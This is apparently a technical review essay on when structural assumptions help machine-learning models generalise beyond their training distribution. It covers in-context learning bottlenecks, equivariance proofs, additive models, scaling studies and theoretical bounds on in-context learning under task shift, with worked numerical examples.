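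Their standard model was an eight-layer transformer in which the new input could attend directly to every example. In the alternative, which had a bottleneck, a four-layer transformer received only the examples and compressed them into a short vector, and a second network made the prediction from this vector and the new input. The second network was either another four-layer transformer or a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention. They matched the number of parameters across models, and the number of examples varied from 16 to 128.

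The bottleneck imposes an explicit assumption that the examples affect the prediction only through a short summary. This is true of most of the tasks. The network must still learn what the summary contains and how to use it.

The tasks included linear regression, regression on sums of sine waves, regression on the outputs of random neural networks, and two kinds of classification. For these tasks, the examples came from the training distribution, but the new inputs had three times the training standard deviation, so the covariate shift was in the new inputs alone. If the training inputs are normal, about 32% of the new inputs lie more than three training standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in training.

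The other tasks tested new combinations of familiar parts. In one, based on the Raven's matrices used in IQ tests, the model had to complete a grid of shapes whose hidden rule combined several simpler rules. Another came from Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules. The researchers kept 100,000 of the game's 167,424 possible sets of rules for testing. The third used data from real experiments in which biologists targeted one or two genes in a cell. The model saw the activity of 5,000 genes in several cells and had to fill in missing values for another cell. The test experiments targeted pairs of genes that had not occurred together in training.

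The bottleneck didn't help. On familiar data, all the models did well, with the standard transformer usually slightly ahead. On the regression tasks with widely spread inputs, every model did much worse, though the standard transformer's performance fell slightly less than the others'. On classification and on new combinations, all the models performed fairly well and about equally. In further linear regression experiments with different model sizes, input dimensions and numbers of examples, the standard transformer reliably beat the bottleneck.

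### Why the right summary wasn't enough

One possible explanation is that the summary missed the latent variables. Mittal and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear model to predict the variables' true values from the summary. The predictions were accurate on most tasks, but not on the harder nonlinear regressions or on classification, where more examples are needed to locate the boundary. Training the summary to contain the true values helped only on Raven's matrices, and only slightly.

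They then replaced the learned prediction network with the true function, which in linear regression multiplies the inferred weights by the new input. Performance outside the training distribution improved substantially, and the model effectively solved most of the tasks. The failure therefore lay mainly in how the prediction network used the latent variables.

A simple argument shows how this can happen for the perceptron. Suppose the summary contains the exact weight z and the correct answer is zx. Increasing z by 1 should change the answer by x, which can be as large as we like. But in the type of perceptron used in the experiment, changing any input by 1 can change the output by at most some fixed amount, however large the other inputs are. The network can approximate multiplication over the training range, but it must eventually fail as x grows. We can't tell from this argument how large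 x must be, but in the experiment the network failed at three times the training spread.

When multiplication is built in, we can calculate how the error changes as the inputs shift. If the inferred weight is wrong by e, the prediction is wrong by ex, so tripling the spread of x around zero multiplies the mean squared error by nine, whatever network inferred the weight. If the weight is exact, the error stays at zero.

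So a true assumption can be too weak to help. The bottleneck ruled out direct comparison with the examples, but it still allowed many functions that agree on the training inputs and differ on inputs farther away. Fixing the prediction function removed that ambiguity.

One notable exception was data from a random neural network, on which the true function did badly. The latent variables in this case are all the network's weights, which Mittal and colleagues suspect are too hard to infer from the examples. Comparing the new input with the examples may then work better, because it doesn't require the weights.

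The experiment also gave the model a true function, which designers rarely have for real data. If the hard-coded function is wrong, inference is misspecified, meaning that the true model lies outside the assumed family (*In-Context Parametric Inference*, 2025). The experiment measured the benefit of correct structure without testing how much a wrong function would hurt.

The bottleneck did make the models easier to inspect. In Alchemy, the researchers could edit the summary as if one of the hidden rules had changed, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. They couldn't find a comparable place to intervene in the standard transformer. This may justify a bottleneck for someone who has to audit a model, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

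These were small transformers trained from scratch on narrow families of tasks, and the bottleneck was deliberately minimal. A large language model is trained on far more varied data and might learn a function such as multiplication over a much wider range. The experiment also kept the distribution of the prompt examples fixed on the synthetic tasks, so it didn't test what happens when that distribution shifts too.

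### What the follow-ups add

In *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), some members of the group returned to the comparison. They trained three kinds of model to improve their answers over several steps, using a new batch of examples at each step. The most structured had a fixed linear form, and a transformer inferred its coefficients. The others were a bottleneck model and a standard in-context learner.

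The tasks included linear regression with 100 coefficients and classification of small images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For each image task, the researchers scrambled the pixels and reassigned the labels. They tested each image model on the dataset it had trained on and on the other one. The table gives errors after ten steps, as percentages for the image tasks and as squared loss for regression. The two structured models used both the examples and the gradients of the loss.

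| Model | Linear regression | Digits → digits | Digits → clothing | Clothing → clothing | Clothing → digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear form | 0.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| Bottleneck | 2.1 | 75.1 | 69.5 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
| Standard | 4.7 | 9.7 | 24.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |

On linear regression, where the fixed form is correct, more structure meant less error, but on images the standard model had lower error in every comparison. When the images shifted from digits to clothing, the fixed form's error didn't rise, while the standard model's rose from 9.7% to 24.2%, still below the fixed form's 32%. Ranking the models by how much their error rose would therefore favor the less accurate one.

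The paper's aim was to test repeated refinement, and it reports the three kinds of model separately, so comparisons between them are rough. The models differ more on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard model had an error of 12.3%, the fixed linear form had 92.5%, and the bottleneck did no better than chance. The linear form is probably not the cause, because linear classifiers usually do well on the pretrained image features used here. It seems more likely that the transformer failed to infer the many coefficients, much as in the earlier exception with random neural networks. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs, a version of the linear model that used only gradients had an error of 14.7%, slightly better than the standard model's 15.9%.

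Other work suggests that a transformer can find latent variables without a bottleneck. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (Hong, Vasudeva and Sharan, 2025) examined the internal computation of language models on controlled reasoning tasks. It found that, when a task required chaining two or more facts, the model identified the hidden concept from the examples and then reasoned with it step by step. This fits the finding that forcing a summary adds little, although the models and tasks are very different.

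What an unconstrained network learns also depends on its training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions and varied how diverse the functions were. With little diversity, the transformers learned a solution that worked only on tasks like those in training. Above a certain level of diversity, they learned one that worked for all linear functions. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, link in-context learning to minimising both the error on the examples and the complexity of the model inferred from them. When the process that generated the data is simple, a preference for simple models can provide some of the benefit of a structural prior.

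## What does a built-in symmetry or functional form guarantee?

The bottleneck that Mittal and colleagues built into their transformers encoded a correct assumption, but that assumption ruled out too little to improve accuracy. Symmetries and additive forms rule out much more, and for both there are proofs that cover inputs unlike any in the training data.

A symmetry is a transformation of the input, such as rotating a scan, that leaves the correct answer the same or changes it in a known way. These transformations usually form a group, meaning that each has an inverse in the group and applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single member of the group. For example, rotations of an image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group of four.

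Let gx be the input x after a transformation g. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and x. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so the output transforms along with the input. For example, a diagnosis made from a scan should be invariant to rotation, while a tumour outline drawn on the scan should be equivariant.

The simplest way to make a network invariant to a set of transformations is to run it on every transformed copy of the input and average the outputs. With quarter-turn rotations, for example, rotating the input only changes the order of the four copies, so the average stays the same. Many designs instead restrict each layer to equivariant operations.

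### The same risk on transformed data

Suppose the true function f* and the model f are both equivariant, and the loss ℓ doesn't change when we transform the prediction and the truth together. Squared distance has this property for rotations. Then

ℓ(f(gx), f*(gx)) = ℓ(g f(x), g f*(x)) = ℓ(f(x), f*(x))

The first step uses the symmetry of the model and the true function, and the second uses the symmetry of the loss. Every transformed example has the same loss as the original, so the average loss is the same too. With noisy outputs, the result still holds if the distribution of outputs transforms along with the inputs.

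A rotation-invariant classifier that is wrong on 5% of upright scans is also wrong on 5% of the same scans after any rotation. This holds even if an opponent who knows the model chooses a different rotation for each scan. This worst-case guarantee needs no data from the new distribution. An unconstrained network trained only on upright scans has no such guarantee.

The guarantee is that rotating the images leaves the model's risk unchanged, even if that risk is already high. It doesn't cover a new scanner or a new kind of tumour. In practice, the risk is exactly equal for quarter-turns but only approximately equal for angles in between, because a photograph rotated by 45°, for example, doesn't line up with the pixel grid.

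### How much data does a symmetry save?

A useful guarantee also has to limit the risk on the original data. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) calculated how much a symmetry reduces that risk. They split a predictor f into its average over the group of transformations, f̄, and a remainder, f⊥. If the target function is invariant and the transformations don't change the input distribution, replacing f with f̄ lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of f⊥. This is because f⊥ averages to zero over the transformed copies of any input, while the error of f̄ is constant over them apart from noise, so the product of the two averages to zero.

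For linear regression they worked out the size of this gain. With d independent normal inputs of equal variance, noise variance σ² and n > d + 1 examples, averaging lowers the expected error by

σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out.

With d = 10 inputs, noise variance σ² = 1 and n = 21 examples, ordinary regression has an excess risk of 10/10 = 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the ten true weights must be equal, so the symmetry rules out nine of the ten directions. Averaging the fitted weights then reduces the excess risk to 0.1. Ordinary regression would need 111 examples to get its excess risk that low. If instead flipping the sign of the first input changes nothing, only the first true weight must be zero, and setting the fitted one to zero reduces the excess risk from 1 to 0.9.

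Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orderings, so the saving here is nowhere near proportional to the size of the group. A linear model with ten weights has only ten directions to rule out. In more flexible models, the size of the group matters more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied kernel ridge regression for smooth functions on closed spaces such as the surface of a sphere. The excess risk is at most proportional to

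(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2))

Here, s is the number of derivatives the function has, V is the volume of the space after merging every point with its transformed copies, and d is the dimension of that merged space. A finite group of |G| transformations divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|.

For example, suppose a quantity on a sphere doesn't change under quarter-turns about the axis or under reflection in a plane through the poles. These symmetries form a group of eight, so 1,000 labelled points are as useful as 8,000. With s = 2 and d = 2, the exponent is 2/3, and the bound on the error falls by a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4. If the quantity is the same at every angle around the axis, it depends only on latitude, so d falls to 1. The exponent then rises to 0.8, and the advantage keeps growing with n.

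Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. However, reaching the full gain may take a lot of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), an earlier analysis of kernel methods, found that there is always a gain, but that it approaches the size of the group only as the sample grows.

These theorems assume that training and test data share a distribution. They bound the risk on the original data, and because the risk on transformed data is equal, the same bound applies there. In practice, a designer mostly gets one of two benefits. The symmetry reduces the amount of training data needed if the scans already come in every orientation, but if they are all upright, it saves little on upright scans and instead extends the model to rotated ones.

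### Predicting a combination nobody has seen

A different assumption concerns how inputs combine. A function of two inputs is additive if f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where f₁ and f₂ can have any shape. Choose reference values a and b. Then f(x₁, b) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(b) and f(a, x₂) = f₁(a) + f₂(x₂). Adding these and subtracting f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) gives

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, b) + f(a, x₂) − f(a, b)

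No term on the right-hand side contains both x₁ and x₂. Suppose patients with neither diabetes nor an infection stay in hospital for 2 days on average, those with diabetes alone for 5, and those with an infection alone for 4. The prediction for a patient with both is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 days, even if the hospital has never treated such a patient. If the three averages have independent estimation errors of equal variance, the prediction has three times that variance.

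If the two conditions interact, the prediction error equals the size of the interaction. When the true average is 10 days, the error is 3 days. For an interaction γx₁x₂, the error is γ(x₁ − a)(x₂ − b), where a and b are the reference values. A combination four units from the reference in both inputs therefore has sixteen times the error of one that is one unit away in both. An analyst who can bound γ can bound the error before seeing a patient with both conditions.

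We can't tell from the three averages whether the conditions interact. An additive rule fits them perfectly, but so does a rule in which each condition multiplies the length of stay, which predicts 5 × 4/2 = 10 days for a patient with both conditions. Both rules are explicit structure, and choosing between them requires medical knowledge.

With continuous inputs, the data must also let us separate the effects of different features. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved that sums of arbitrary functions of separate features can extrapolate to new distributions if the features' covariance matrix is well-conditioned, meaning that no weighted sum of the features has a variance close to zero. The features may occur in very different combinations at test time, but each feature's own distribution must be similar to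 its distribution in training. Dong and Ma describe their assumptions as stylized.

A linear example shows why the covariance matters. Let two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ in training, and let the fitted model be wrong by t(x₁ − x₂). Its mean squared error is 2t²(1 − ρ) in training and 2t² at test time if the features are then uncorrelated. The error doubles if ρ was 0.5, but increases a hundredfold if ρ was 0.99, because the two features were then nearly equal in training and the mistake had little effect on the predictions.

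### Additive images

So far the analyst could observe x₁ and x₂. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same reasoning works when a model is given only images and must infer the underlying factors, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their model has an encoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into an image. The decoder is additive, meaning that it splits the numbers into blocks, produces one image from each block and adds the images together.

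They proved that such a model finds the right factors, with each block corresponding to one object, and that it then draws correct images for every combination of positions that the objects have separately occupied. The order of the blocks and the scale on which each one records a position remain arbitrary. The conditions are demanding:

- The real images are additive too, and both decoders are smooth and invertible.
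- Different positions of an object give different images of it.
- The images depend on the positions in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If everything were linear, the model could mix the two objects' positions in each block and fit just as well.
- The training positions form a single connected region.
- The model reconstructs the training images perfectly. The theorem gives no bound for a small reconstruction error.

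To test this, the researchers generated images of two balls, each at a height between 0 and 1, and left out every image with both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could draw the missing images, but an ordinary decoder couldn't. The researchers also scored how well the learned factors matched the true heights, with 100 as a perfect score. The additive model averaged 91.5 on images like those in training and 89.5 on the unseen combinations, while the ordinary model averaged 70.6 and 73.7. Both models had very small reconstruction errors in training, so training error would not have revealed the difference. When the training positions didn't form a connected region, the additive model's score dropped, as the theorem would suggest.

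Occlusion breaks the assumption that the decoder is additive. If each ball has brightness 1 on a black background and one ball hides part of the other, the true brightness in the overlap is 1, but an additive decoder gives 2. In the experiments where the balls could overlap, the researchers removed images with occlusion from the data.

A designer can weaken the assumption by using larger blocks. Putting two interacting objects in one block lets the decoder represent their interaction, but the training data must then include the combinations of those two objects. Lachapelle and colleagues call this a trade-off between identifiability and expressivity. They also note that finding the right factors isn't enough for extrapolation unless something restricts the decoder. This fits the earlier result that Mittal and colleagues' models often inferred the right latent variables but still failed on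 distant inputs.

### Values outside the training range

Additivity covers new combinations of input values seen in training. It doesn't determine f₁ at a value of x₁ that never occurred in training, so the prediction there depends on the designer's model of f₁.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces joined at kinks. If we move away from the training data in a straight line, we eventually pass the last kink, after which the output is exactly linear. Such a network can be accurate far from the data only if the true function is close to linear in that direction.

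Suppose a network has learned x² between −2 and 2 and has no kinks outside that range. The slope of x² at 2 is 4, so the network predicts about 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. At x = 10 it predicts about 36 instead of 100. Kinks outside the range would change these predictions, but the training data don't determine where they fall. Giving the model x² as an input makes the correct function linear in that input, so a linear regression on it would be exact at any distance from the training range. This works only if the designer knows that the true function is quadratic.

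### What a false symmetry costs

A six turned upside down is a nine. Suppose a dataset contains 60% sixes and 40% nines, and every shape of six turns into a shape of nine that is equally common among the nines. A classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give a six and its upside-down copy the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Its lowest possible error is 40%, which it reaches by labeling every image "six". A larger model or more data can't reduce that error, whereas a classifier without the invariance could reach zero.

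The same argument applies to any group. An invariant classifier gives every transformed copy of an input the same label, so its error on those copies is at least the fraction of cases that don't have the most common label. If sixes and nines each make up 10% of a dataset of ten digits, and the nines are rotated copies of the sixes, a rotation-invariant classifier will get at least 10% of the dataset wrong. This minimum would be lower for real handwriting, because many people write a nine with a straight stem and a six with a curved one.

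Exact invariance to a small rotation implies invariance to larger ones, so a designer can't avoid the problem by allowing only small tilts. If a 30° tilt never changes a classifier's label, then six of them, which make a half-turn, can't change it either. Training on slightly tilted copies, known as data augmentation, avoids this because it only encourages similar answers.

Imposing a false symmetry can still reduce error when data are scarce. In the earlier regression with ten inputs, the true weights might be slightly unequal, with squared deviations from their average that add up to 0.09. If the inputs have variance 1, averaging the fitted weights adds 0.09 to the error and removes 9/(n − 11), so it reduces the error overall when n is below 111.

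| Examples | Excess risk, ordinary regression | Excess risk, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 111 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,011 | 0.01 | 0.091 |

With 21 examples, the false assumption removes about four fifths of the excess risk, but with 1,011 it makes the excess risk nine times as large. More data cannot bring the excess risk below 0.09 under this assumption.

The digit classifier's designer would notice the problem, because the training error would also be high. Rare exceptions are easier to miss. A network that is invariant to mirror reflection can't distinguish a normal chest X-ray from one from a patient whose heart is a mirror image of the usual one. So few people have this condition that the average error would barely change.

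### Does scale make structure unnecessary?

A common objection is that building in a symmetry is wasted effort because a large network can learn it from enough data. AlphaFold 3, a prominent model of protein structure, does not use an equivariant architecture. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests the objection on simulated collisions.

Each scene contained three to ten rigid objects. The models received the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicted their positions at the next moment. The correct answer is equivariant to rotation, reflection and shifts in position, provided that the direction of gravity is part of the input and rotates with the scene. One model was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a transformer with these symmetries built in. Both also had other structure built in, since neither depended on the order of its inputs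 and both moved each object as a rigid whole.

One set of experiments held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant model did better than the ordinary transformer, especially with little data. Augmenting the transformer's data with randomly transformed copies closed the gap when it trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept a smaller lead.

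In the other set, data were effectively unlimited and the training budget ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary one's at every budget. The best loss at a budget of C operations closely followed these curves:

ordinary: 1.03/C^0.268  equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

According to the first curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. However, these are nominal operation counts, and two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant software was less efficient, so the equivariant model's practical advantage could be much smaller. The curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations, but the confidence intervals for their exponents overlap too much for that prediction to be meaningful.

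Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. They trained four network designs to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, using up to 34 million molecules and a single pass over the data. In the table, a larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as the resource grows. The last column is calculated from the compute exponent.

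| Network | How it represents geometry | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Model-size exponent | Loss remaining after 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 72% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 40% |

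Measuring training time on identical hardware gave the same ranking, so for this task the ranking doesn't depend on using nominal operation counts. Neither an added penalty nor data augmentation matched the built-in symmetry. Penalizing wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule left the compute exponent unchanged and required about six times as much compute for training. With 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting but only restored its usual exponent, so eSEN's lead kept growing.

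Symmetry alone can't explain these results, so the study is better evidence for rich equivariant designs than for equivariance itself. EGNN and eSEN both respect rotation, but their compute exponents differ much more than those of EGNN and the unconstrained network. Giving eSEN more detailed geometric features also raised its exponent without adding any new symmetry. The networks also differ in depth and in how many atoms they process at once, and the largest unconstrained network had 79 million parameters while the largest eSEN had 3.7 million.

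Neither study measured how loss scales outside the training distribution. Brehmer and colleagues tested on the same kind of scenes they trained on, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested on molecules held out from the same dataset. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh still found a large gap in scaling exponents when they repeated the comparison on a more varied collection that included metal complexes and biomolecules, but they again trained and tested on the same mixture.

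By the proof above, an exactly equivariant network has the same error when molecules are rotated into orientations that never occurred in training, so no experiment is needed for this kind of shift. If the molecules contain unfamiliar elements or many more atoms than the training molecules, rotational symmetry doesn't bound the error of any of these networks, and neither does a lower loss on familiar molecules.

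## What does in-context learning guarantee when the tasks change?

An in-context learner gets its assumptions from its training tasks rather than from a built-in symmetry, so any guarantee for it has to depend on how those tasks compare with later ones. The strongest such guarantee is in Ma, Wang and Samworth's *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*.

In their setting, a task is a distribution over inputs and outputs, such as one hospital's patients, and each prompt contains n examples from one task. The pretraining prior π and the test distribution μ are two distributions over tasks.

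If we knew π, the best prediction would be the posterior regression function, g_π. It averages the predictions of every task in the prior, weighting each task by its prior probability and by how well it fits the examples. This gives the lowest mean squared error on tasks from π, so training on many such tasks pushes a network towards g_π, even if nobody can calculate it directly.

### A bound with two terms

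Ma and colleagues prove that the network's excess risk on the test tasks is at most

4R√((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E) + 2 · (mean squared distance between g_π and the truth on tasks from μ)

R bounds the size of both the true average outputs and the network's predictions. E is the pretraining error, which is how much the network's risk on the prior exceeds that of g_π. It equals the mean squared difference between their predictions.

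The chi-squared divergence, χ²(μ, π), is 0 if the test distribution μ is the same as the prior π. If the test tasks all come from one part of the prior, in their usual proportions, then χ² + 1 is one divided by that part's probability. A divergence of 3 could therefore mean that every test task comes from a part of the prior with probability 1/4.

With R = 1, a divergence of 3 and a pretraining error of one millionth, the first term is 4 × √(4 × 0.000001) = 0.008. The table gives this term's value in other cases.

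| Pretraining error | Divergence 0 | Divergence 3 | Divergence 99 | Some test tasks outside the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.4 | no limit |
| 0.000001 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.04 | no limit |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | no limit |

The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which covers the case where the network's errors fall mostly on the tasks that become more common. This can make the bound very loose. If no task becomes more than four times as common, the mean squared gap between the network and g_π is at most four times the pretraining error, so the first term could be 0.000008 instead of 0.008.

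More pretraining reduces only the first term, because the second doesn't involve the network. Suppose a task is a single number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each example is that number plus noise of variance 1. If the true number is 3, the posterior mean from nine examples has an expected squared error of 0.18, and a network with unlimited pretraining would only reproduce that estimate. With 99 examples, the error falls to about 0.011. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly finds that, in linear regression, dependence on the pretraining task distribution decreases as the prompt gets longer.

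### Adapting to a difficulty nobody states

The prior in the theorem mixes tasks of several difficulties. Smoother functions are easier to learn because nearby examples give more information about them. For a function of d inputs with smoothness β, the excess risk is at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β + d)), which is the best possible rate even for a method that knows β.

The network achieves this rate without being given β because g_π weights functions by how well they fit the examples. Rough functions can take many more shapes than smooth ones, so a smaller share of them will pass close to a given set of points on a smooth curve. Suppose half the functions in the prior are smooth and half are rough, and one in 1,000 of the smooth functions fits the examples but only one in 100,000 of the rough ones does. The posterior then gives the smooth functions 99% of the weight.

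The same reasoning covers functions that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, with the number of sums, r, replacing d in the rate. With smoothness 2 and five inputs, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 178 times as many examples. If the function depends on a single weighted sum, the same reduction takes about 18 times as many.

The constant in front of the rate doesn't depend on the size of the shift, as long as the divergence from the relevant difficulty level stays below a chosen limit. A higher limit requires a larger network and more pretraining tasks, but the theorem doesn't specify how many. The amount of pretraining needed can also depend on n.

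Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give more explicit rates for a simplified transformer that pays equal attention to every example. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the gap to the Bayesian prediction is proportional to

m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network computes, α measures the smoothness of the Bayesian prediction, D is the number of inputs plus one, p is the number of examples in a prompt and N is the number of pretraining prompts, each with its own task. Longer prompts shrink the middle term but leave 1/N unchanged, so they can't fully replace a larger number of tasks.

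They also prove that the extra error from not knowing a task's family falls exponentially with the number of examples, if each example favours the true family on average. In their experiments, a GPT-2 transformer closely tracked the Bayesian prediction and, after a few examples, approached the accuracy of a predictor that knew the family. But these results assume the mix of tasks stays the same, and their one theorem about shift covers only changes in the inputs.

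### What the lower bound adds

Ma and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average error over tasks, which is how in-context learning is scored. Even a method that knows the test distribution μ can't improve on the network's rate, though it may have a smaller constant. The usual proof of optimality, a lower bound on every method's error on the hardest task, wouldn't be enough to show this, because the average error could be much lower.

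This requires that no task be more than a fixed number of times as common under μ as it is within its difficulty level in the prior. Without such a condition, μ could consist of a single function, and a method given μ could predict perfectly without examples.

### What the simulations measured

Ma and colleagues tested the theory on functions that apply an unknown curve to one weighted sum of five inputs. They trained a 24-layer transformer on curves with four levels of smoothness, with 30 examples in each prompt. To create a shift, they drew some of the curves' coefficients from the range 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1.

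Across 100,000 test functions, errors were similar with and without the shift, and smoother functions had lower errors. The logarithm of the error was roughly linear in the theoretical exponent. This linear relationship is only indirect evidence for the rate, because the number of examples stayed at 30.

The transformer may also be more robust in this test than the bound suggests. Each shifted coefficient has twice its original density over half its original range, which doubles χ² + 1. If ten coefficients shift this way, the divergence from that smoothness level is 1,023. With R = 1 and a pretraining error of one millionth on that level, the first term is about 0.13.

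### Where the guarantee ends

If those coefficients were drawn from between 1 and 2, outside the prior's range, the divergence would be infinite and the theorem would give no bound on the error, however much the network was pretrained. The network may still do well, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also assumes that the examples and the new input come from the same task, so it doesn't cover a prompt of last year's patients if this year's are different. It bounds the average error over tasks, and the error on individual tasks can be much larger. In the example with a first term of 0.008, the mean squared gap between the network and g_π is at most 0.004, which still allows a gap of 0.1 on 4% of the test tasks.

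The two-term bound holds for any network whose predictions stay within the limit R, but the proof that E becomes small assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible training loss. Real training takes gradient steps and may not find that network. The results also cover only regression with squared loss, and Ma and colleagues leave classification, heavy-tailed noise and dependent data to future work.

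### Networks that generalise by missing their target

When a network trains on a finite list of tasks, almost every new task is outside its prior. Suppose it trains on hospitals where the effect of a pollutant is either 1 or 3, and is then tested on one where the effect is 2.6. The posterior regression function converges to 3, the nearest value in the prior. Its squared error at an input of 1 stays near 0.16 however many examples the prompt contains, whereas ordinary regression would converge to 2.6.

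*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers have this problem. Each task was a linear regression with eight weights, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. The researchers trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, then tested them on new weights drawn from the same normal distribution as the training weights.

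With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian estimator for those tasks, doing very well on them and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, the best method for the whole normal distribution of tasks. The Bayesian estimator's predictions also moved towards ridge regression, but much more slowly.

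The researchers also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Just below it, training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more specialised to them and worse on new ones. Above it, more of this data moved the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though a predictor specialised to the training tasks would have had a lower training loss.

This result is awkward for the theory, whose guarantee improves as the network approaches the posterior regression function for its pretraining tasks. Here the network solved new tasks because it differed from that function, and a network that minimised the pretraining loss perfectly would have failed on them. Larger networks also needed more varied tasks. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a four-layer network and about eight times as high for an eight-layer one.

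The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the number of weights in the problem doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although covering the space of possible tasks would take exponentially more. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights, lowered this threshold but also made predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training contains some implicit preference of this sort, but they don't identify it. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also concludes that a trained transformer does not perform Bayesian inference when the tasks shift.

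### Tasks from an unfamiliar region

The new tasks in that experiment lay among the old ones. Goddard and colleagues tested tasks farther from the training tasks. Their transformers switched from a specialised solution to a general one as the training tasks became more diverse. Each task was a length-1 vector of ten weights, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They trained the transformers on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction, which form a cap on the sphere, and tested them on the rest.

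Goddard and colleagues found that the switch happened at an angle of about 120° without noise and 135° with it. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well on all tasks, including those almost opposite the centre of the cap. A Bayesian estimator that uses the training distribution as its prior can't do this, because that prior gives no probability to tasks outside the cap.

These angles are more demanding than they sound, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere's surface and one of 135° contains more than 99%. The unseen tasks were far from the training tasks, but they covered only a small part of the sphere. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more, which contain at least 0.7% of the surface, showed some ability outside the cap, but their accuracy fell there.

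Specialisation also helped when prompts were short. Networks trained on narrow caps then beat ordinary least squares on tasks from inside the cap, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers.

### When the architecture supplies the structure

For very simple networks, theory can partly explain success outside the prior. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a single linear attention layer trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Unlike the results above, it describes the solution that this training procedure finds. The trained layer handles task shifts easily, but not shifts in the input distribution.

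To see where this tolerance comes from, suppose the layer averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples, multiplies the result by a learned matrix A, and takes the inner product with the new input. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average approaches the true weight vector w as the prompt gets longer, so the prediction is correct for any w that A leaves unchanged.

Now suppose each training task has a nonzero weight on either the first or the second input, but never on both. With long prompts, training makes A leave both kinds of weight vector unchanged. Because A is linear, it also leaves their sums unchanged, so the layer can solve a new task with weights (1, 0.5). The Bayesian estimator for the training tasks would converge to (1, 0), with an error of 0.25. But the layer can't solve a task that depends on a third input if no training task did. Training sets the part of A for that input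 to zero, because it would only add noise during training.

The layer's linear form is an explicit structural assumption here, and it extends the learned rule to tasks that have zero probability under the prior. In the same line of theory, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), by Kwon and colleagues, studies linear regression tasks in terms of low-dimensional subspaces.

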